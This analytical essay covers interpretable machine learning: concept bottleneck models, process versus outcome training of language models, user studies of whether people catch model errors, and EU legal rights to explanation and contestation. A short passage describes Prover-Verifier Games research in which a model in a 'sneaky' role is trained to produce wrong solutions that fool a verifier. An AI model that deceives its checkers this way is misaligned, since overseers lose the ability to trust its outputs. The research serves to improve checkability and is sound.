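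Exposing the steps can also improve a model considerably. Skirzyński and colleagues had models check completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid if all 27 rows, columns and blocks contain each digit once. The models could pass a board to a person when unsure, but had to be right on 99% of the boards they judged. The bottleneck model, whose concepts were the 27 conditions, judged 80% of the boards without help, while the end-to-end network judged 3%. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the end-to-end network had to learn the whole rule at once and was rarely confident enough to judge a board. They expect the same advantage in checking whether official documents are complete, which also requires many separate conditions to hold.

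### Where the bottleneck's accuracy comes from

Relying only on the named steps may lose more accuracy than the published gap suggests. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues trained classifiers on the attributes that annotators recorded in each bird photograph, instead of the majority-vote labels for the species. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while a jointly trained bottleneck, which had to predict its attributes from the image, identified 72.6%.

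The difference must come from something other than the recorded attributes. It might be legitimate, since the recorded attributes contain mistakes and an image shows differences of degree that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as a rough reference point, not a ceiling. They also tested models that could score each concept only from a small patch of the image. When a bottleneck used the whole image, its concept scores carried enough information to identify 72% of the birds. This fell to 43% with patches 33 pixels wide and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Part of the drop would occur even if the scores carried only information about the concepts, because small patches also make shapes and patterns harder to recognise.

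Even with 33-pixel patches, the model often used the bird's head to score concepts about its body, wings and tail. The head is a good guide to the species, and the majority-vote labels give every bird of a species the same attributes. Someone who disputed "brown wing" by pointing at the wing would be contesting a score that was based on the head.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a similar effect of training. When the concept list was incomplete, accuracy fell only if training gave heavy weight to predicting the concepts correctly. When that weight was low, leakage kept accuracy about as high as with a complete list. A joint model that seems to lose no accuracy may therefore be relying on leakage.

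A residual path, which Debot and Marra call a sidechannel, recovers accuracy more openly. To measure how much a model depends on this path, they propose that an auditor replace its contribution with one that doesn't vary between applicants, rerun the decisions and count the share that stay the same. If 60% stay the same, the other 40% depended on information that no applicant could read. Debot and Marra found that leading models of this type depended heavily on the path when developers trained them only for accuracy. An organisation could use the measure to report the share of decisions that depend on the path alongside the accuracy it adds.

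### Readable steps in eye care and lending

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam et al., 2018) describes a system that DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London developed for three-dimensional eye scans. One network turns the scan into a map that labels each point as a type of tissue or a sign of disease, such as fluid. A second network receives only the map and recommends how urgently the patient needs a specialist. The system recommended the wrong urgency for 5.5% of 997 patients, while the two best clinicians in the comparison, working from the scans alone, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%.

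The map also made the system easier to repair. On scans from a different make of machine, the error rate rose to 46.6%. The researchers retrained only the network that draws the map, and the rate fell to 3.4% in a smaller test. They didn't need to retrain the other network because a correct map means the same thing whichever machine took the scan. These figures show that a staged model can be accurate enough for a demanding medical task, but they compare the system with clinicians rather than with an end-to-end network, so they don't measure how much accuracy is lost by using the map.

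The lending example comes from computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's group at Duke University. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), Chen, Lin and colleagues describe a model they built for a challenge from the credit-scoring company FICO, which had released data on about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit. The model sorts 23 facts about each applicant into ten groups, such as late payments and recent credit inquiries, calculates a risk for each group, and combines the ten risks in a weighted sum. The researchers report that the model is as accurate as neural networks.

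An applicant can see which group of facts counted against her and recalculate the result. But the two systems expose different kinds of steps. A region on the eye map is a claim about the patient that another scan or an expert can show to be false. The risk from late payments is calculated from the bank's records. The applicant can show that a record is wrong or argue that the formula is unfair, but no separate fact would prove the risk itself false.

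### Is the trade-off a myth?

Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that making a model readable need not reduce its accuracy. On carefully prepared tables of meaningful facts, she argues, simple methods usually perform about as well as complex ones. A readable model also helps its developers notice errors in the data, and correcting them can make the next version more accurate than an opaque one. In her best-known example, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial tool.

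She also argues that if a great many models fit the data about equally well (predictive multiplicity), at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. This is a reason to search for such a model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, and the search can take considerable skill and computing time.

The philosopher Alex John London, also writing in 2019, argued that in medicine accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. This is a reasonable defence of an opaque model that careful trials have shown to benefit patients overall. It is less helpful to a patient who believes the model was wrong about her, since she cannot use its average performance to locate the mistake.

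In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz try to settle the matter with a stricter definition, under which two aims trade off only if they cannot both be satisfied and the choice between them is hard, with each option better in some relevant respect. They argue that, once someone has specified the task and its purpose, either one model satisfies both aims or one option is clearly preferable on grounds of knowledge, without moral judgements. They note that the debate has centred on predictions about people, such as creditworthiness, and extend it to medical images and scientific discovery.

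Rudin's position is convincing for the lending model but much less so for the bird photographs, where no one has written down a short list of attributes that would let a model match the end-to-end network's accuracy. Grote and Buchholz are right that many apparent trade-offs disappear when examined closely. Where a gap in accuracy remains, deciding whether to accept more initial errors for a better chance of correcting them also involves judging who should bear those errors.

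*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger version of Rudin's claim, calling the trade-off "an artefact of model design". It reports that language models built to its conditions match ordinary ones of the same kind. The conditions assume an idealised user with a fixed vocabulary, a settled way of applying each word, and limited time to reason. The model must use the words as the user does, and its output must not change unless the concepts do. But the two care assessors who disagreed about whether standing by counts as "help" share no settled way of applying that word, so a model could meet the conditions for one of them and not the other.

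### Training language models on steps or on answers

Developers can train a language model to reason by rewarding only its final answers (outcome training) or by rewarding each step that a person or another model judges correct (process training). Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The methods produced similar rates of wrong answers, and outcome training needed fewer labels. But reliable steps required feedback on the steps, or a scoring model that imitated such feedback. In their best system, 3.4% of correct answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier result.

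In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained scoring models to pick the best of many attempts at harder mathematics problems. A scorer trained on individual steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. However, people had to supply about 800,000 labels for the training on steps.

A correct step can still be hard to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, also with school mathematics:

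1. A small model, the verifier, learns to judge whether a solution is correct.
2. Training rewards a larger model for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. In a "sneaky" role, training rewards the larger model for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

People with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions as this training went on. When the researchers trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to judge, but it was more accurate than the model trained to be checkable. The researchers call this difference in accuracy a "legibility tax".

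Later developers mostly rewarded answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek reports that rewards based mainly on correct answers raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Adding a reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also tried process rewards but found them difficult to use at scale.

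In mathematics, checking the steps has sometimes improved accuracy, while making them easy to read has slightly reduced it. Unlike these problems, a care decision has no answer key, and two competent assessors may disagree about a step. The argument graphs that Freedman and colleagues tested were closer to this kind of judgement, and the better version was only a few points less accurate than asking the model directly.

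### How many errors must challenges fix?

A less accurate model can still leave fewer wrong decisions if people manage to correct more of them. Suppose the care agency makes 10,000 decisions. An end-to-end model gets 800 wrong and a staged model 1,000. If challenges fix 5% of the end-to-end model's errors, 760 remain. The staged model does better only if challenges fix more than 240 of its errors, or 24%. In general,

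share to fix > 1 − (end-to-end errors / staged errors) × (1 − share fixed with the end-to-end model)

which here is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24. If the staged model made only 820 errors, challenges would need to fix just over 60 of them, or about 7%. A small gap in accuracy is therefore fairly easy to make up, and a large one is not.

The robot tests give some idea of how much corrections can help. The end-to-end network made 1,200 errors per 10,000 robots. A bottleneck with the right concepts made 1,550, which fell to 800 after a program corrected every concept. A bottleneck with an incomplete list of foot shapes made 2,240, and correcting every listed concept still left 1,430, so even successful challenges to all of them would not have made it as accurate as the end-to-end network.

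Choosing the model that is more accurate before any corrections can also be a mistake. Skirzyński and colleagues stopped one bottleneck from using the concept "has knees", which its detector could not recognise. This made the model more accurate before corrections, but correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points. The model that still used "has knees" gained about 8 points and ended up more accurate.

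Challenges can also overturn correct decisions. If the exposed steps lead reviewers to reverse 1% of the staged model's 9,000 correct decisions, they add 90 errors. Suppose the end-to-end model, which gives people less to dispute, has only 10 such reversals, bringing its total to 770 errors. Challenges to the staged model must then correct more than 320 of its original 1,000 errors, or 32%, for it to end up with fewer errors than the end-to-end model.

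Even that figure is too low if only some errors lead to complaints, and people who wrongly receive care have no reason to complain. If half of the staged model's 1,000 errors are wrongful refusals, all 320 corrections must come from those 500 people, so 64% of them must complain and win. If only one in ten complains, challenges can fix at most 50 errors. The agency would then make fewer mistakes with the end-to-end model, unless its staff used the exposed steps to catch errors before it issued decisions.

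## Do people find the errors when they are shown the steps?

To catch a mistake before a decision goes out, a caseworker at the care agency has to notice that a finding is false, correct it and stop relying on the recommendation that followed from it. In most tests of concept bottleneck models, a program that already had the right labels made the corrections. Fewer tests have used people, and their results are less encouraging.

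### Fraudulent emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with 705 people in total. In the first, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the second, 342 people looked at photographs of birds and decided whether each showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Everyone judged ten items with one of four levels of support:

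- no help
- the model's label alone
- the label and six concepts, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird, each marked as detected or not
- the same display, with concepts that people could switch on or off to see whether the label changed

The model was right about eight of the ten items, whichever of the three kinds of help people received. The instructions warned people that the model could be wrong, and the five most accurate people at each level of support won £5. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer was correct.

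| Support | Emails, all | Birds, all | Birds the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label alone | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% |

People did better on emails with any of the three kinds of help than with none, and the three kinds did not differ significantly overall. But on the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts as well as the false label classified 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. Letting people change the concepts did not improve this further.

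People with no help did about as well on those emails as people who saw the concepts, so the result does not show that people find errors when they see the steps. The concepts seem to have protected readers from a misleading label, which is useful, but they did not reveal mistakes that readers would otherwise have missed. No form of support in either experiment significantly improved on unaided judgement where the model was wrong.

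With birds, the benefit came from people accepting more of the model's right answers. On the birds the model got wrong, people who could change the concepts were right 60% of the time. The overall results imply roughly 69% for people with no help, 55% for those who saw only the label and 50% for those with fixed concepts. These differences could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons, but they give no reason to think that the concepts exposed the model's errors.

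The researchers also included more of the email model's mistakes than a user would normally meet, since it was right about 92% of its test emails. People who saw the concepts accepted roughly 87% of its right labels and overruled 68% of its wrong ones. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 92% of the time, their accuracy would be

0.92 × 0.87 + 0.08 × 0.68 ≈ 0.85

which is worse than the model alone. This is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers chose emails that were harder than usual. But staff who overrule an accurate model freely can easily add more errors than they remove.

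### Which findings did people change?

People were more likely to change the concepts that the model had got wrong than those it had got right. In the email task, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. In the bird task, they changed 33% and 5%. But they left most of the model's errors unchanged in both tasks.

True findings usually outnumber false ones, so even a low rate of mistaken changes can result in many mistakes. If one of the six findings were false for each item, people would change 22 false findings and 45 true ones over 100 emails, and 33 false findings and 25 true ones over 100 birds. Not all of these changes would be attempts at correction, because the instructions also invited people to experiment.

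Some of the changes people made to email concepts may have been reasonable disagreements. When two of the researchers labelled the items separately, they agreed on 90% of the bird concepts but only 74% of the email concepts. Judging whether an email has an "operational tone" is more subjective than checking a bird's chest for stripes. On birds, people were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they had not. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

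Bogani and colleagues conclude that changeable concepts help most when people are unsure of the answer but can easily check the concepts. This is plausible, and it fits the care assessors' disagreement about what counted as "help". However, the bird task was both less familiar and easier to check, so the experiments can't separate the effects of these two differences.

### The third who changed nothing

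About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so (31 of 87 with emails and 30 of 86 with birds). The paper's most favourable result depends on excluding such people. With everyone included, people who could change the bird concepts were right 83% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 79% for the label alone. After the researchers excluded the 30 who had changed nothing, the figure rose to 86% and the difference became barely significant (p = 0.049).

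The excluded people may have been less careful. Leaving them out of one group while keeping equally careless people in the other would create a difference even if changing concepts had no effect. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection but doubt it explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement with emails.

Their supplementary figures make this reply less convincing, because the exclusion also raised the odds ratio for emails, though by less than for birds. Compared with people who had no help, the group with changeable email concepts had 1.65 times the odds of a right answer before the exclusion and 2.04 times after it. With birds, the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.69.

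The published averages imply that people who changed nothing were right roughly 77% of the time, against 82% for the group whose bird concepts were fixed. Both groups saw the same labels and concepts, so they should have done about equally well if they were equally careful. With only 30 people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that part of the gain came from who chose to use the controls.

Another complication in the bird experiment is that the researchers excluded 209 of the original 551 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Most of those who failed had been working without the model's help. If the checks removed careless people, the remaining unaided group was unusually careful, which would make the model look less helpful than it was.

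### Correct findings without better decisions

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept bottleneck models on people, including specialists. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, with help from a model that was right about seven of them. They could use sliders to adjust 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale".

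Seven of the twelve specialists used the sliders. They made 93 adjustments between them, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The adjustments generally made the concepts more accurate, but the model's diagnoses were no better afterwards and tended to get worse with more adjustments. The specialists who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not.

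The sliders may still have made the specialists less likely to defer to the model. Those who never used the sliders chose the model's diagnosis 82% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time. Those who used them agreed with the model's original diagnosis in 66% of the cases where they changed a slider. But there were only a dozen specialists, and they chose whether to use the sliders, so the difference could easily be due to the people or the images.

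In a second experiment, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts described the cards on the table. Of the 52 who could adjust the concepts, 23 did so. Seeing the concepts significantly improved players' choices, but adjusting them did not. With the better of two models, players who saw the concepts chose the best move 91% of the time, compared with about 85% for those who saw only its advice. That model was right 99% of the time on its test data, so both groups relied on it too little and would have done better by following it.

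Furby and colleagues suspect that the models weighted the concepts differently than their users did. A dermatologist who correctly removes "scale" and sees no change in the diagnosis learns that scale did not decide the case, but still doesn't know what did.

Bogani and colleagues point out weaknesses in the earlier study. It had only 13 Blackjack players in each group, and a slider is an odd way to say whether the dealer holds a particular card. There was also no comparison group of specialists working without the model. Still, the earlier study is the only one of these experiments in which professionally trained people corrected the steps.

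### When seeing more makes people notice less

A reader can also have too much to check. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. The model used two or eight facts about each apartment, and the screen either showed or hid how much each fact added to the price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation could explain a difference between the groups.

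The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the calculation stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, even though seeing it should have helped them notice the error. The researchers found the same effect in a second experiment with prices typical of the whole country.

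People who saw the two-fact calculation understood the model well enough to guess its predictions better than the other groups, but they were no better at judging when to follow it. When the researchers reanalysed the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights had done worst on ordinary apartments.

Two changes to the procedure helped. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its calculation corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and people who saw the calculation did almost as well as those who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The care agency could likewise have a caseworker record her own view of the notes before seeing the model's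 output, and flag applicants who are unlike most others.

These experiments tested a different kind of mistake from the one in the bird task. The apartment did have three bathrooms, so checking each fact would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in *h*, which combines the facts, and people had to recognise that the usual value of a bathroom didn't apply. A caseworker who is good at spotting a false finding may be much worse at spotting a rule that doesn't fit the applicant.

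Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, also found that people consider at most 32 concepts useful. Some explanation methods at the time used hundreds or thousands, and the full bird models have 112. But the 2022 study was about post-hoc explanations, and a list short enough to be useful may still be too long to check for errors. Bogani and colleagues used six concepts to keep the task manageable, and Furby and colleagues put theirs in a scrolling list. Neither team varied the number, so their results don't show how many concepts it takes before people stop noticing mistakes. The apartment experiments suggest that even eight items can be too many when people also have to follow how they combine.

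### Readers of a language model's reasoning

A written explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people, who relied more on a language model's answers when these included supporting details, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A consistent explanation of a wrong answer is therefore the most likely to mislead readers who have no source to check.

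Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether readers notice specific faults in reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one piece of reasoning about whether the behaviour shown in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked each reader whether the reasoning contained an error, and then how far the reader agreed with the verdict.

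| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Readers caught most contradictions and inventions but missed most omissions. Since 15.5% reported an error where there was none, some of the correct reports must have been lucky guesses. If 15.5% of readers would report an error in anything, only about 28% of the others noticed the missing step. The rates may well be lower in everyday use, because nobody asks readers to look for an error.

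People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Confident phrases such as "it is evident that" made errors harder to notice, and readers reported an error 40.5% of the time, compared with 47% when the wording was neutral. Their agreement and trust hardly changed.

Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with a verdict reported fewer errors. Agreement may make people less critical, but participants were asked about errors before they were asked whether they agreed, so finding an error may have made them less likely to agree. The study used moral questions as a deliberately hard test, because readers cannot look up the right answer. A caseworker can at least compare the model's reasoning with the assessor's notes.

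Omissions are a particular concern because they were also the most common fault in reasoning that six models wrote without deliberate errors. An automated check found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of these reasoning chains. Another model can help find them, but its accuracy depends on the prompt. A checking model found 31% of the missing steps with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the types of error. It wrongly flagged 20% of sound chains with either prompt. With a prompt aimed at omissions, it found 90% of the missing steps but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains, which would leave a caseworker with a lot of needless checking.

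Reporting that something is wrong is also easier than finding the faulty step. *Critical or Compliant?* asked only for a yes-or-no answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) asked readers to choose the faulty step, and the researchers compared that choice with the step they had altered. Someone contesting a decision needs to find the faulty step in order to correct it.

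Real chains of thought are often hard to read closely. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that the chains were long and repetitive, and that premises were hard to connect with conclusions when the model corrected itself. Some participants started looking for errors in the model's plan, others in its main assumptions. To check a step, they searched the web or relied on their own knowledge.

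Summaries of a model's reasoning are easier to follow than the reasoning itself. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers rated how easily they could follow each step, giving DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning a median of 3.46 and summaries of it 4.54. But correcting a summary doesn't change the model's answer, so summaries may be the least useful version for contesting a decision.

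### People reading about themselves

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were in an operator's position. They judged emails, birds or other people's dilemmas, knew little beyond what was on the screen, and risked at most a small bonus if they were wrong. The results may not apply to decision subjects, because their knowledge and motives are different.

A care applicant's own knowledge should help most with finding omissions. A caseworker who reads "up and dressed when I arrived" has no reason to suspect anything is missing, but the applicant can compare the model's reasoning with what happened that morning.

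One result from a much less serious setting supports this. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier system that recommended documents using a profile of concepts for each user. When people edited the concepts, the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. People know their own interests best, and these users had no reason to misreport them, since the profiles were used to find them something to read.

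An applicant for care has a reason to distort the truth, or may sincerely judge a borderline finding in her own favour. If people read more critically when they disagree with a verdict, someone who has just been refused may catch errors that a caseworker would miss, but she may also dispute true findings. A personal stake doesn't always make people critical, however, since the novice counsellors tended to accept the machine's scores of their own sessions. To find out which tendency is stronger, researchers would have to show people true and false findings about themselves and make something they care about depend on the result.

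## What does the law entitle a person to see and challenge?

The care applicant may be the person best placed to notice a false finding about herself, but she can dispute it only if she knows about it. The legal questions are whether she may see the model's intermediate findings, whether she may have a false one corrected, and whether the agency must then decide again. Lawmakers mostly had input data and finished decisions in mind, so lawyers often have to infer the answers for intermediate findings.

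### Two rights in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, calls the decision subject the "data subject" and the organisation responsible for using her data the "controller". Article 15(1)(h) lets a person subject to an automated decision obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for her. Article 22(3) gives her at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision.

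Article 22 covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It prohibits them unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards in Article 22(3) apply to decisions based on contract or consent. A public care agency would normally rely on a law instead, and that law must contain its own safeguards.

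Article 22 does not apply if a caseworker genuinely makes the decision and only consults the model, so whether a person can rely on the article depends on what counts as an automated decision.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

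In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit score is itself a decision, not merely a preparatory step, if it plays a determining role in whether a bank gives credit. Otherwise, a refused applicant could be left without an explanation. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would not have to give one because it had made no decision, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

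The CJEU also held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the three rights in Article 22(3). That would help the care applicant if such a law allowed her agency to automate its decisions.

The ruling depends on how lenders use the score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost all applicants with a low score, and the CJEU relied on that finding, according to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog. A score that lenders treat as one consideration among many might not count as a decision.

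A credit score is an intermediate step between a person's records and the bank's answer, so the CJEU's ruling on credit scores could matter well beyond lending. Suppose an outside company gives the care agency a probability of 0.44 for an applicant, and caseworkers almost always refuse people who score below 0.5. The company's score would probably count as a decision even if a caseworker signed the refusal. But the court did not consider a single finding inside a model, such as "needs help to get out of bed". Treating each finding as a separate decision would go far beyond the judgment, and there is little need to do so if the model's final output already counts as a decision.

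### What the organisation must explain

Another credit case settled how much an organisation has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

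An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling nevertheless decided that the company had complied, although it had told CK nothing more. When she challenged this, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data the company had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
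- the value CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company's account was true.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirms that Article 15(1)(h) contains a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how it reached the result. It cannot avoid this by saying the calculation is too complex. According to the CJEU, the right exists mainly to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

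But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarised the judgment as requiring detailed information on "the data and formulas". This seems to overstate the ruling, since the CJEU also cited guidelines under which an organisation does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

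Exposing a model's steps therefore doesn't automatically satisfy the law. The care agency could fit its three findings and their weights on one page, with a sentence on how they led to the refusal, and that might well be enough. Thousands of words of a language model's reasoning probably wouldn't be enough, even if faithful. The organisation may still provide the full text, but it must also give the applicant an explanation she can follow.

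### Seeing a finding and correcting it

A person's right to see her data is separate from her right to an explanation. Article 15(1) lets her obtain a copy of her personal data and check that it is correct. In CK's case, the CJEU indicated that this data includes both the facts Dun & Bradstreet had collected about her and the credit profile it had created.

By the same reasoning, the care applicant could probably ask for the entry "needs help to get out of bed: 0.2", because the agency's model generated that information about her. Neither credit judgment decides this, however, and the agency could cite the older judgment in *YS and Others* (2014) in reply. There the CJEU held that the facts about a residence-permit applicant in an official's note were personal data, but that the official's legal analysis was not. A finding about getting out of bed looks much more like a fact than a legal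 analysis. The agency could more easily withhold a finding such as "does not meet the legal test for care".

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. The right is easy to apply when a bank's file on someone contains a court judgment against somebody else. It is less clear how it applies to a predicted value of 0.2, because the agency can say that the record is accurate, since the model did predict 0.2. The applicant's best answer is probably that the agency treated the prediction as a fact about her, and that it was false. This argument would be easier to make if the model had recorded a plain "no".

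Article 22(3) does not expressly require the agency to remake the decision after a correction, but a right to contest would mean little if nobody had to reconsider. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 call for a reviewer who has the power to change the decision and who examines all the relevant data, including anything new from the person concerned. The guidelines are not binding, and even following them would not require the agency to rerun the model with the corrected finding or reach a different result.

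In practice, organisations may have a lot of freedom to decide what a review involves. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, observe that the rules lack clear guidance on implementation and that the courts could not cope if everyone took their challenge to court. They expect that organisations, standards bodies and out-of-court procedures will be the main means of making these rights usable.

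### Who decides what stays secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its trade secrets excused it from telling CK anything more. This argument had support in Austrian law, which generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret.

The CJEU rejected the general exclusion. An organisation that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Concern for secrecy should not be a reason to refuse all information.

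The Houston teachers' scores came from a company that kept its calculations secret. Under the CJEU's rule, the company could not have had the final say on what to withhold, though the teachers might still have seen only part of the calculation.

Independent access is especially useful when the evidence includes other people's data. CK's expert wanted to compare her score with others produced by the same rule, and an authority could do this without showing CK the other people's records. But the authority needs time and expertise, and CK must be able to bring her complaint to it. She was refused a €10 phone contract, and the CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian court ruled in her favour.

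### Does Article 86 of the AI Act apply yet?

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. Article 86 of the Act lets a person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a compliance guide from Agent Liability EU, notes that this right can apply even when a human helped make the decision.

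Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems for judging job candidates, creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The list would probably cover the care agency's model. Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation, but it does not mention individual findings and gives her no right to correct them or to have the agency decide again.

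It is hard to say whether she can use Article 86 now. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the AI Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, while the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies.

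An organisation could argue instead that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. On this argument, no Annex III system would legally be high-risk before that date. The literal reading seems somewhat stronger, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, but a court could reasonably decide either way.

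Even if the right already exists, the duties that make it useful take effect later. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people that they are using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. This duty has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. The supplier's duty to give an organisation the information it needs is also postponed. Until December 2027, the care applicant might therefore have a right to ask about a system that nobody has to tell her about, and the agency might not know enough to answer.

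Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the postponed requirements will apply to an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if it is substantially modified after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

In November 2025, the European Commission published a package containing the AI Omnibus, which did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, and a separate proposal that would reword it. Under the Commission's wording, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This would allow more automated decisions but would not change the rights in Article 22(3).

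### Does a right to contest imply a right to an explanation?

For years, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave anyone a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71 but not in Article 22. Recitals are introductory text that helps courts interpret the law, but they are not binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that people therefore had no right to an explanation of a particular decision. Their opponents replied that a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it.

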